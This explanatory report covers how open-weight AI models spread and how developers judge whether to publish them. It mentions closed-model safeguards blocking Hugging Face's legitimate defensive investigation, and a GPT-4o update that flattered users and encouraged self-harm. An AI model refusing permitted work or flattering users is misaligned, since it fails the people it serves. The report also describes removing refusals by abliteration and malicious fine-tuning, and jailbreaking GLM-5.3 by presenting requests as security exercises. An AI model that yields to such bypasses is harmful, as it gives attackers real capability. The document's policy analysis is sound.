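# Limiting the spread of dangerous AI models when no central party controls them

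## How open models spread and where they can be stopped

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they determine how the model responds to users, so anyone who has them and a powerful enough computer can run the model. The developer of an open-weight model puts this file on the internet for anyone to download, as the American company Meta did with Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1. If such a model later proves dangerous, for instance because it gives people real help building a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks, the developer cannot recall the copies. Limiting its spread then depends on many separate companies, governments and individuals, none of whom controls all the copies.

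The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "open-weight" a more accurate term for most of these models than "open source", which press reports often use. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that many developers withhold the training data or the full code. An outsider needs both to rebuild a model from scratch but can run and alter it with the weights alone, so the weights matter most when a model is dangerous.

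### Models on a server and models in a file

Most people use AI models without holding the weights. The model runs on a company's servers, which receive each request and return only the answer. Other software can connect through an application programming interface (API). The company can monitor how customers use the model, limit their requests, ban abusers, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these powers and notes that the developer loses all of them over any downloaded copy.

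*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that OpenAI hosts with one whose weights it published. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it runs on its own servers. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. OpenAI also published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when the paper was written. If a similar fault had turned up in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected file, but nobody would have had to install it.

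Keeping a model on a server does not prevent misuse. CBS News reports in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that Anthropic found people using its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic banned and reported the accounts. The misuse had already begun, but because the system was closed, Anthropic had the chance to notice it and cut it off.

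Some safeguards are separate programs that check requests and answers for harmful content, and anyone who runs a private copy of the model can leave them out. Others are behaviours that the developer has trained into the weights, chiefly refusing harmful requests. These are copied along with the model, but they can change through fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data. Fine-tuning is a common and useful way to adapt a general model to a language that the developer neglected or to the work of a particular profession. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, warns that fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident, sometimes even when the training examples are harmless.

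Some people deliberately alter a model's weights so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, and often publish the result under a label such as "abliterated" or "uncensored". The alteration need not teach the model anything new, because it gives users access to what the model had already learned. WXXI News reported in *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (May 2026) that Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing AI models, had over 6,000 "abliterated" models, up from about 600 in 2024. CBS News later found more than 8,000 using the same search term. These figures count listings, many of which can come from one original model, and they don't show how many people use the models or for what.

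### From the developer to a running copy

Until a developer publishes a model's weights, it holds the only copies and can test the model, withhold it or release it in stages. Tse and colleagues, describing their own co-author's release, report that Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. Vetted security partners examined the model first, then Z.AI widened access and offered an API, and it published the full weights only after the safety evaluations. A developer can also lose control of the weights if someone steals or leaks them. After publication, the developer can see download totals and whatever users choose to report, but it cannot observe how people use the model.

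Companies that supply chips, rented computing power and training data also have some influence, even earlier in the process. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024), written for the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, maps an open model's whole route, starting with these suppliers.

The model usually goes next to a hosting platform, a website that stores models and offers them for download. Hugging Face is the best known, and ModelScope is another. A platform can see the files, their descriptions, the accounts that upload them and the number of downloads. It can take a model down or ask users to identify themselves before they download it. It also has influence because it makes models easier to use. A file of weights is of little use without software that can load it, instructions for reading it and a format that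 fits the user's machine. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) argues that Hugging Face, which combines storage, file conversion and loading features built into popular software, is nearly unavoidable for people who run models on their own computers. This is true for people who want convenience, but someone with a copy of the file and the right software can do without the platform.

Once a model is on a platform, other people make derivatives of it by fine-tuning it, merging it with other models or compressing it, which usually means storing each weight less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Whoever makes a derivative can test it again and keep the safeguards in place, and the platform can inspect the upload, but the link to the original is easy to lose. Tse and colleagues note that conditions on a model's use do not reliably survive when someone uploads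 an altered version. Researchers have methods for working out which model a derivative comes from, but someone willing to put in some effort can defeat those methods. Successive alterations may also take place in several countries, which makes it hard to settle who is responsible for the harm a derivative causes.

Few people have the equipment and knowledge to alter a very large model, but a single capable team can strip the safeguards and publish the result for everyone else to download. Tse and colleagues therefore advise developers to judge a model by the worst that a well-equipped group could get out of it, and to set a lower danger threshold for open weights than for a model on a server.

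The next stage after derivatives is private copies, which sit on hard drives and company networks where no outsider can count them. *AI Goes Off the Grid* (2025) describes changes to a downloaded model as invisible to any external monitoring. Only the person who has a copy can see or delete it, and they can pass it on by any means that moves a file, including peer-to-peer networks.

### How large a model is

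The sheer size of the file might seem to hold copying back. One of the largest open-weight models is Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The documentation page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives 2.8 trillion parameters, which is to say 2.8 trillion separate weights, and a format that uses about 4 bits for each. At exactly 4 bits the sum is:

2.8 trillion × 4 bits = 11.2 trillion bits = 1.4 trillion bytes = 1.4 terabytes

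A fast fibre connection carries 1 gigabit, or a billion bits, per second:

11.2 trillion bits ÷ 1 billion bits per second = 11,200 seconds ≈ 3.1 hours

The real file is slightly larger. Willison's (2026) release-day note, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives its size as 1.56 terabytes, which would take about three and a half hours to download. It is probably larger because parts of the model need more than 4 bits per weight. On a connection a tenth as fast, the estimated 1.4 terabytes would take about 31 hours. A model with 120 billion parameters at 4 bits each fills 60 gigabytes and takes eight minutes to download on the faster connection.

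Any of these files fits on an ordinary external hard drive. If a platform takes one working day to handle a complaint about a new model, many people will already have had time to download it, even if it is the largest.

Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters at each step, which reduces the computation needed to run it, but the machine must still hold the whole file. The compatible machine on Moonshot AI's page in Dell's catalogue is a data-centre server with Nvidia B300 chips. Most holders of a copy would have to rent such hardware or pay a firm to run the model for them, and either supplier could intervene. A firm that rents out computers knows who its customer is and how heavily the machines are used, but not necessarily what they are computing. A firm that runs the model for customers can also read their requests. Willison counted seven firms already offering Kimi K3 through one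 marketplace on the day the weights were released, so a customer refused by one could have gone to another.

This obstacle also weakens over time. Developers train small models on a large model's answers, a technique called distillation, and DeepSeek published several such models alongside R1. These have some of the large model's ability and run on ordinary computers, so people can use them without going through a supplier.

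Once a model has reached its users, limiting the harm it causes is sometimes easier than controlling the model itself. Srikumar and colleagues give the example of sexual images of real people made without their consent. The developer can keep harmful pictures out of the training data, a hosting platform can ban models built to make such images, and the makers of image apps can add detection and a way to report abuse. If these measures fail, social media companies can still limit the spread of the images without access to the model.

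### What it means that no central party can act

The phrase covers three situations, and a remedy for one of them may be useless in another.

In some cases no central party controls the model. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of a model that runs on a customer's own machine and contacts no commercial service. Nobody could monitor it from a common point, and a government could issue orders only to the owner, whom it would first have to find. The same problem can arise during training, when many people's computers train a model together and no single operator runs the project. The remaining protections are any limits already in the weights and defences that do not depend on the model, such as better computer security or checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

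In other cases, several parties each have real power over their own part, but none can bind the others. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can judge a model too dangerous to publish while another freely publishes it after little evaluation. The first company's caution then protects the public only until the second releases its model. Platforms in different countries are in a similar position. An agreement among the parties could help, as could laws that reach all of them or measures that reduce what each loses by holding back.

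Sometimes one party has the authority to act but uses it too late. Somebody fine-tuned a language model on posts from a notoriously hateful section of the forum 4chan and put it on Hugging Face. Hugging Face soon removed it, according to *AI Goes Off the Grid*, but people could still download it elsewhere. A faster response might have reduced the number of copies, but only a decision before publication would have prevented them.

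### Four questions to ask of any measure

Measures to limit the spread of open models differ in whose cooperation they need. A developer can test its own model without asking anyone, but a ban on models stripped of their safeguards works only to the extent that hosting platforms take part, and some have less reason to than others. Srikumar and colleagues divide fifteen possible measures among developers, adapters, hosting services and makers of applications. They warn that these groups can each leave responsibility to the others when each has its own incentives and sees only its own part.

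A single defector can also do a lot of damage. This is unusually true of open weights, because a developer can publish a closed model at any time and no one can reverse the release. If a hundred people delete their copies, they achieve little if one person uploads the file again. Some other measures still help when someone defects. If one firm that rents out computers ignores a rule, the firms that follow it still make large-scale use harder and more expensive.

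Failures are harder to detect when people run private copies of a model. A company that runs a model on its own servers may find misuse in its records, as Anthropic did. With private copies, the first sign may be a crime or an attack, and investigators may never learn which model was involved. Özcan and colleagues are right that the absence of a catastrophe so far does not show that open models are safe. The same lack of information makes it difficult to show that a measure has worked, or that a release did harm that would not have happened anyway.

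The last question is what legitimate users would lose under the measure, which depends on what open weights are good for. Researchers need direct access to the weights for some studies of how models work inside, and Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with enabling independent safety research on a near-frontier model. Companies can build products without first paying to train a large model, which lets small firms compete. A hospital can process patient records on its own computers; *AI Goes Off the Grid* cites researchers who used local models to remove names from radiology reports. Users with local copies also depend less on a few large companies that can raise prices, record every request or end a service. Tse and colleagues add that open weights give countries and communities outside the leading laboratories some say in how AI develops.

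Restricting open models can take a tool away from the people the restriction is meant to protect, including defenders against cyberattacks. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models for part of its investigation because the safeguards on Anthropic's closed models had misclassified the defensive work as an attack and blocked it. That same month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, published a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing in part that openness helps people find and fix weaknesses. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thought it at least as likely that open weights would make safeguards harder to develop. Both sides have a commercial stake in the question, and the Hugging Face incident alone does not settle it.

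Much of this loss depends on how many models a measure covers. Tse and colleagues confine their framework to models at or near the frontier, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* would withhold weights only for its highest tier. Small firms, hospitals and most researchers could continue as before under such a rule. The loss would fall mainly on those who study or defend against the most capable systems, who would need some other form of access.

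## Judging whether a model is too dangerous to publish

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer has to predict what strangers will do with them, possibly years later. Testers can only measure how well the model performs particular tasks today. Their conclusions depend on which tasks they choose, what they compare the results with and how hard they try to elicit dangerous behavior.

### Naming the harm and choosing a baseline

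"Dangerous" is too vague to test, so testers first have to name a specific harm. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it assessed whether they could help with biological weapons and with cyberattacks. These harms need separate tests because a model that can't help with one might still help with the other.

Tasks within one area also differ in how close they come to real harm, as two tests in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) show. The AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test AI models for the British and American governments. ExploitBench gives a model 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, and asks it to write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to attack. A weak model may only make V8 crash, while the best can run code of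 their own choosing, which lets an attacker take over the target. "The Last Ones" tests a longer attack, in which the model starts inside a simulated company network of about 20 machines and has to complete 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

The testers then need a baseline for measuring marginal risk, which is the harm that a release makes possible beyond what existing models and other sources already allow. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) examines whether publishing the models would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. It reports that on most evaluations another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b.

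If every developer compares its model with the latest open one, each can truthfully report a small increase in dangerous capability, but the total increase after ten releases may be large. A fixed limit avoids this problem because it doesn't change when a competitor publishes a model. OpenAI also used a fixed limit when it asked whether an attacker could raise gpt-oss-120b to the level of capability labeled "High" in its own safety rules.

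The baseline also includes what people can do without a model. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that researchers can already find many of the flaws that advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos find. This lowers the marginal risk from skilled attackers. A model can still add risk by letting less skilled people do the same work or skilled people do far more of it.

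### Testing the model that an attacker would have

Testers have to run the model without the filters and account checks of the developer's service, because an attacker with a private copy would not face them. Otherwise they may mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. For this reason, UK AISI and CAISI switched off the system-level safeguards on the American closed models in their comparison.

A high refusal rate on harmful requests does not show that a model is safe to publish, because the rate describes only the original file, which others can alter after publication. Anthropic tried abliteration, a technique that suppresses the pattern of activity associated with refusing, on Z.AI's GLM-5.3. According to ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ* (2026), this took about 2,200 hours of chip time and cost about $4,400. On three standard collections of harmful requests, the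 altered model refused about 3%, 2% and 12%. Its science scores were about the same as before, and its scores on some cyber tests fell by only a few per cent.

A determined group could also train a model to do more than it already can. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried this on gpt-oss before OpenAI, their employer, published it, using a method they call malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they trained the model on tasks related to creating a biological threat and let it browse the web. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. For cyberattacks, they trained it on capture-the-flag exercises, where a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

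The altered gpt-oss still did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that was below the High level in both areas. It might have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

This test is demanding because few attackers could train a model as well as OpenAI can. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work. The company kept the altered models private. Outsiders can fine-tune the public weights to see whether they get further than OpenAI did, but a bad result would come too late to stop the release.

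### How much margin is enough

A model that scores just under a danger limit is a poor candidate for release, because the developer cannot take it back if the test was slightly wrong. For gpt-oss, the margin was the gap between the altered model and o3 plus the gap between o3 and the High level.

Small tests leave a lot of room for error. Kimi K3, for example, never managed to run its own code in the 41 ExploitBench tasks. Suppose that its true chance of success on each task was p, and that the tasks were equally hard and independent of one another. The chance of 41 failures in a row is then (1 − p) multiplied by itself 41 times. To find the highest p that would still produce such a run one time in twenty:

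(1 − p)^41 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.07

A model that succeeds 7% of the time could therefore plausibly fail all 41 tasks by chance. A 7% success rate would be enough for an attacker with hundreds of targets.

Testers can also fail to get the best out of a model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports that AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to improve their performance. The margin also has to last after release, because people keep building better software around the same weights.

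Other errors make a model look more dangerous than it is. The Last Ones has no defenders and doesn't penalize a model for setting off alarms. Code remembered from training can also inflate results. The AI security company Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source software. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that remembered code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code may notice a planted change without being able to find a flaw that nobody knows about.

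There is no agreed formula for turning these uncertainties into a number. Tse and colleagues advise setting a lower danger threshold for open weights, which in effect means a wider margin, but how much wider is still a matter of judgement.

### What testers found in 2026

UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot AI's deadline for releasing the weights. In The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open model on cyber tasks, reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so six and seven times. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The best American models could run their own code in 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

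*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites these results as a sign that the alarm about open models may exceed the threat, but that depends on which models Kimi K3 is compared with. The American models ran with their safeguards off, and the public cannot get them in that form. An attacker's realistic alternative was GLM-5.2, and Kimi K3 was clearly better than that. Kimi K3's safeguards also did not prevent it from attempting the attacks.

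AISI also estimated how far open models trail closed ones. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short security tasks, some suitable for a data analyst and others for an expert with ten years' experience, and compared their results with those of closed models. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on the short tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released that February, and about as well in The Last Ones as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. Defenders who can use the best closed models have roughly that long to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. AISI warned that it could not predict from this estimate whether open models would repeat the large jump that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5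 had made in April.

By September, Anthropic had concluded that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete exploits without human help (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that in 410 attempts on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced 50 complete exploits and Mythos Preview 56. On this test, GLM-5.3 lagged Mythos Preview by about four months. In another experiment, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built an exploit by combining a recently disclosed flaw in Chrome with another known flaw. The job took 20 minutes of a person's attention, eight hours of the model's work and $20.40 at Z.AI's prices.

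Anthropic sells access to closed models and competes with Z.AI, so it stands to gain if people come to see open models as dangerous. Its most striking figure is that attackers can bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, but this range covers quite different attacks. According to ITmedia, the 64% came from presenting the request as part of a security exercise. Supplying some of the reasoning in which the model decides whether a request is safe raised the figure to 92%, and the 100% came from the abliterated version. Fasano and colleagues report that the attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. But outsiders cannot abliterate Claude, so the difference is partly due to how the two companies distribute their models.

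Other evaluations support the finding that GLM-5.3 is unusually capable. Fasano and colleagues note that CAISI had reached a similar conclusion on 17 September. Irregular gave the model 13 attack scenarios. It refused none and completed three, the company's best result for an open-weight model. Leading closed models had completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 scenarios in separate tests, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*, so a considerable gap may remain. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported Z.AI's own claim that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws. That score put it ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.AI and Anthropic both had something to gain from describing the model as powerful, so the independent tests are stronger evidence.

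The two companies' accounts of the safeguards are harder to reconcile. Baptista and Chen reported that when Z.AI began its staged release in August, it said it would strengthen the safeguards in the two weeks or so before it published the weights, and limit the most sensitive cyber functions to verified users. Z.AI can verify users on its own service, but it can't use that check to control who uses abilities that remain in the published weights.

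### What attackers have done with open models

Laboratory tests do not show whether attackers would use these models or whether they would succeed. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, recovered the records of a Chinese attacker who had set a DeepSeek model to find and attack servers by itself. All of the model's attacks failed, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026). The attacker also targeted more than 460 systems by hand and succeeded three times.

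In October 2026 the American security company CrowdStrike described two campaigns that went much further. Both used ARTEX, free software that gives a language model hacking tools and splits the work of an intrusion among several copies of it. In the first, an attacker stole data from South Korean financial firms, mainly using DeepSeek v4.1-flash, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026). The attacker also used GLM-5.3 and two closed models, Grok 4.6 and Claude. Two of the firms, both banks, reported breaches affecting 25,000 and 40,000 people.

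A China-linked group that CrowdStrike calls VAPOR PANDA ran the second campaign. Relying mainly on DeepSeek, it targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), a CrowdStrike executive said that a person hacking by hand typically enters up to 40 commands an hour and that ARTEX could exceed 1,500. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers were active inside nine organisations, but it put the number compromised at about 140, including cases where it had only moderate confidence. A person gave the instructions throughout, and iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* quotes a Google researcher who saw no evidence yet of hacking without any human involvement.

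CrowdStrike has a commercial interest in its advice to potential victims, which includes installing detection software like its own. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026) reproduces that advice. The Korean banks also reported the breaches, so CrowdStrike is not the only source for them.

None of this shows whether publishing the weights made the attacks easier. Attackers can also reach DeepSeek's models through the company's API, and the documentation for ARTEX suggests that it works with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models too. To attribute the harm to publication, investigators would have to show that the attacks would have been harder without it. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* offers some evidence that they would have been. TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, found that Chinese hackers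 favoured DeepSeek because it was cheap, weakly guarded and easy to customise. The firm had recorded no incidents involving the more powerful Kimi K3, which it thought was too expensive for the hackers to run. A developer that tests only for peak ability could therefore miss the danger of a cheaper model that attackers prefer.

### What defenders gain

When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, it used GLM-5.2 for work that closed models had blocked. CAISI (2026) had finished assessing the model on 8 July and found that its safeguards allowed help with developing exploits. Someone testing for misuse would count this against the model, but Hugging Face needed a model that would work with attack code.

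Closed developers can instead give selected defenders special access. Anthropic let trusted organisations use Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, and Fasano and colleagues report that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Such a programme helps organisations that already have access, but one without access may have no time to apply during an attack.

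The benefits of publishing a model, like the risks, should be measured against what is already available. Defenders can keep using GLM-5.2 even if no successor is published, so the case for publishing a more dangerous successor depends on what defensive work it could do that GLM-5.2 cannot. The incident at Hugging Face shows that an open model can be valuable in an emergency, but not that every stronger model would add much.

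### Who decides, and how mistakes come to light

Governments can test a foreign model even when they have no power over its release. UK AISI and CAISI could warn about Kimi K3, but they could not order a Chinese company to wait. As the number of developers deciding for themselves grows, so does the chance that at least one misjudges its model. Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging its model safe and publishing it. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%.

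An evaluator that every developer trusted would help, but national institutes have a credibility problem too. A Chinese developer could reasonably want a second opinion on findings from CAISI, which is part of the US Department of Commerce. When CAISI tested DeepSeek's models in 2025, the Commerce Secretary announced that "American AI dominates". Cybernews' *DeepSeek advances Chinese Communist Party narratives, has security shortcomings* also criticised CAISI's claim that an American model was cheaper to use, because CAISI had compared DeepSeek's very large V3.1 with the relatively small GPT-5-mini.

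Evaluators can disagree even when they use the same test. In the British and American results, the best closed models ran their own code in about half of the ExploitBench tasks. In Anthropic's results, Mythos Preview built a complete exploit in about 14% of attempts. The testers may have used different models or allowed them different amounts of time or help. Kimi K3's zero in 41 and GLM-5.3's 50 in 410 also come from different testers, so they don't reliably measure progress between July and September. Evaluators could reduce such disputes by publishing their set-ups and testing at least some of the same models. AISI and CAISI both judged GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks, which makes that finding more convincing than either result alone.

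If a developer withholds a model's weights because an evaluator raised an alarm, no disaster follows, whether or not the alarm was justified. A false alarm may therefore become apparent only when someone else publishes a similar model and little harm results, or when defenders can show that they needed the withheld model.

A missed danger can also stay hidden for a long time. Unit 42 found its attacker because the AI agent had misconfigured a file server and exposed the whole operation. CrowdStrike learned much about the Korean campaign from folders the attacker had left open to the internet, and other researchers found thousands of hackers' screenshots on a public shared drive. A more careful attacker with a private copy of a model would leave much less to find.

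## Agreements among developers to withhold weights

No single authority can make developers under different governments all withhold a dangerous model. They can still follow a norm, a rule that each developer keeps because it expects the others to keep it and would lose something by breaking it.

### How a norm works without an enforcer

Developers need a shared idea of what is too dangerous to publish. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Z.AI (then called Zhipu AI), promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. But each company was to define its own thresholds, so one could publish a model that another would have withheld without either breaking its promise.

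Outsiders also need to see who complies. Anyone can check whether a developer has put weights online, but outsiders can't easily check what it tested beforehand or why it held a model back. A company that withholds weights may fear misuse, or it may earn more by selling access. Published test results help outsiders tell which, especially when someone other than the developer ran the tests.

Reputation gives developers some reason to follow a norm of withholding weights, because a company with a bad name for safety can lose business customers, staff and the goodwill of governments. This risk matters to a large firm but very little to an anonymous group that wants to publish one model and disappear.

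A developer is more willing to withhold weights if its rivals do the same, because then none of them loses customers to the others. The threat of retaliation sustains similar agreements in trade, where a country that faces new tariffs can impose its own. Retaliating in kind works badly with weights, because answering one dangerous release with another would add to the danger. Developers would have to use milder penalties, such as refusing to share safety research with the firm that broke the agreement.

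OpenAI tried to start a norm of this kind with GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. It feared that people would use the model to mass-produce misleading news and spam, so at first it published only the smallest of four versions. It released larger ones in May and August and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then other people had trained similar models. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish his but changed his mind after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere. In August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had studied at Brown University, published their own version of the largest model, so the restraint of OpenAI and Leahy no longer kept such a model from the public.

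Biologists who design proteins with AI made a broader set of promises in March 2024, with more than 90 initial signatories. They agreed to avoid research likely to cause overall harm and to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. The DNA promise costs a laboratory little, and its purchase records would show whether it had complied. Screening also adds a safeguard at a step most harmful designs would have to pass through to become physical substances, whereas a cyberattack has no comparable step. The biologists set no capability level at which they would withhold a model, so their commitments give AI developers an example of cooperation but no threshold to copy.

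### DeepSeek's three levels

In a document on how its models work, DeepSeek said that it published all its model weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, alter and sell them. On 3 December 2026 it set out conditions under which it might stop doing so in a 12-page policy summary. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) described the summary the same evening.

DeepSeek assesses each model separately for use on its own servers and for publication of the weights. Approval for the servers does not extend to the weights (Exame, 2026), so customers may be able to use a model through the API that they cannot download. The assessment covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation of people and loss of human control. If DeepSeek might publish a model, it tests that model without the filters that protect its online service.

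In each of the four areas DeepSeek compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and with a reference set of frontier models. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) notes that an overall benchmark ranking does not decide the matter. A model with middling general ability can therefore reach the top level for cyberattacks alone. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* and 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, describe the levels and the approval that each needs:

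| Level | Ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek must do before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Complete the ordinary safety evaluations |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Analyse the model against the company's red lines, reduce the risks, obtain approval from its ethics committee and consider a staged release |
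| L3 | Equal to or above the frontier | Meet the demands of red-line analysis and committee approval, and record internally that a sufficient safety margin remains |

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek regards as unacceptable. The company took its approach from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026). The analysis considers where a model would run, who or what might cause harm with it, and which of its abilities would make the harm possible. If a new model matched the best closed models at writing exploits, DeepSeek would place it at L3 for cyberattacks, estimate the risk remaining after any safeguards, and compare that estimate with the red line. If the estimate was too close to the red line, DeepSeek could postpone the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability, as 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策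 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026) reports. It could also offer the model only on its own servers.

Much depends on what DeepSeek counts as a safeguard. Its evaluators examine a model's tendencies as well as its abilities, and 刘 gives the example of a model that can deceive people but does not tend to. This distinction makes sense for a model on a server but is less useful for published weights, because fine-tuning can change a model's tendencies. A safety margin that consisted mainly of good behaviour would not last long after publication.

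Nobody outside the company can easily check the margin either, because DeepSeek records it internally and has not defined "sufficient" numerically. According to the Bulgarian article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, the company acknowledges that its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and on an international discussion that has only begun. The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from teams that include safety, law, product and operations, so some members will be judging a release that their own teams want. Inviting outside experts is optional.

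DeepSeek has accepted some outside scrutiny. It commissioned Concordia AI to assess its V4-Pro model, and 程 reports that Concordia AI published the results on 25 November. DeepSeek also promised to publish a model card (a short description of the model and its evaluations) with every general-purpose release. These steps make it easier to check whether the company keeps its commitments. But Concordia AI was working for DeepSeek and had co-written the framework behind the red lines, so a second evaluator with no such ties would help.

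The policy's status is uncertain. 观察者网 found on 4 December that the document was no longer on DeepSeek's website, and relied on copies others had saved. DeepSeek may have taken it down to correct it or because it had reconsidered. The company had described its rules as precautions it would revise as expert opinion and international agreements developed, according to Delo.ua's *DeepSeek ограничит доступ к своим самым мощным моделям ИИ из-за риска кибератак*. It had not named any model it would withhold.

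### A limit that moves

Because DeepSeek defines its levels by comparison, a model can drop to a lower level without changing. For example, if the strongest open model scores 60 on a cyber test, the best closed model scores 80 and a new DeepSeek model scores 65, the new model is at L2 and needs a red-line analysis and the committee's approval. If another company then publishes a model that scores 70, DeepSeek's model falls to L1 and needs neither.

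Any developer, including one with no safety policy, can loosen DeepSeek's standard in this way. DeepSeek can also loosen it, since each model it publishes at L2 may become the new reference. The reference may already be high. If GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests, is the strongest open model for cyberattacks, DeepSeek may treat anything weaker as L1.

The boundary between L2 and L3 also rises whenever a closed developer improves on the frontier. If the lag of 4 to 7 months that AISI estimated for cyber tasks persists, other firms' open models will overtake today's frontier within about half a year, and a model that DeepSeek places at L3 now would then be at L1. For such a model, the policy would act as a delay, which could still help people repair software before attackers get the same abilities.

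DeepSeek reasonably defends comparing models this way because, when a more dangerous model is already public, withholding a weaker one may prevent little harm and deprives researchers and businesses of it. But attackers sometimes prefer a cheaper model to the strongest one. DeepSeek v4.1-flash, the main model used in the attack on South Korean banks, might well have qualified for L1, since stronger open models were available.

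DeepSeek could reduce the drift by running the red-line analysis, which uses a fixed limit, at every level. It could also keep the same reference models for a year at a time. Either change would require the company to do more work on models that turn out to be harmless, and sometimes to withhold a model while customers downloaded a rival's.

### What other Chinese developers changed

Several Chinese companies had already become more cautious by the time DeepSeek published its policy. The journalists Ding and Anderson reported in November 2026 that Alibaba had introduced its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Alibaba did not give up open weights altogether, since TechNode listed a smaller model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, among its open releases in early December. Tencent instead reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot AI did much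 the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

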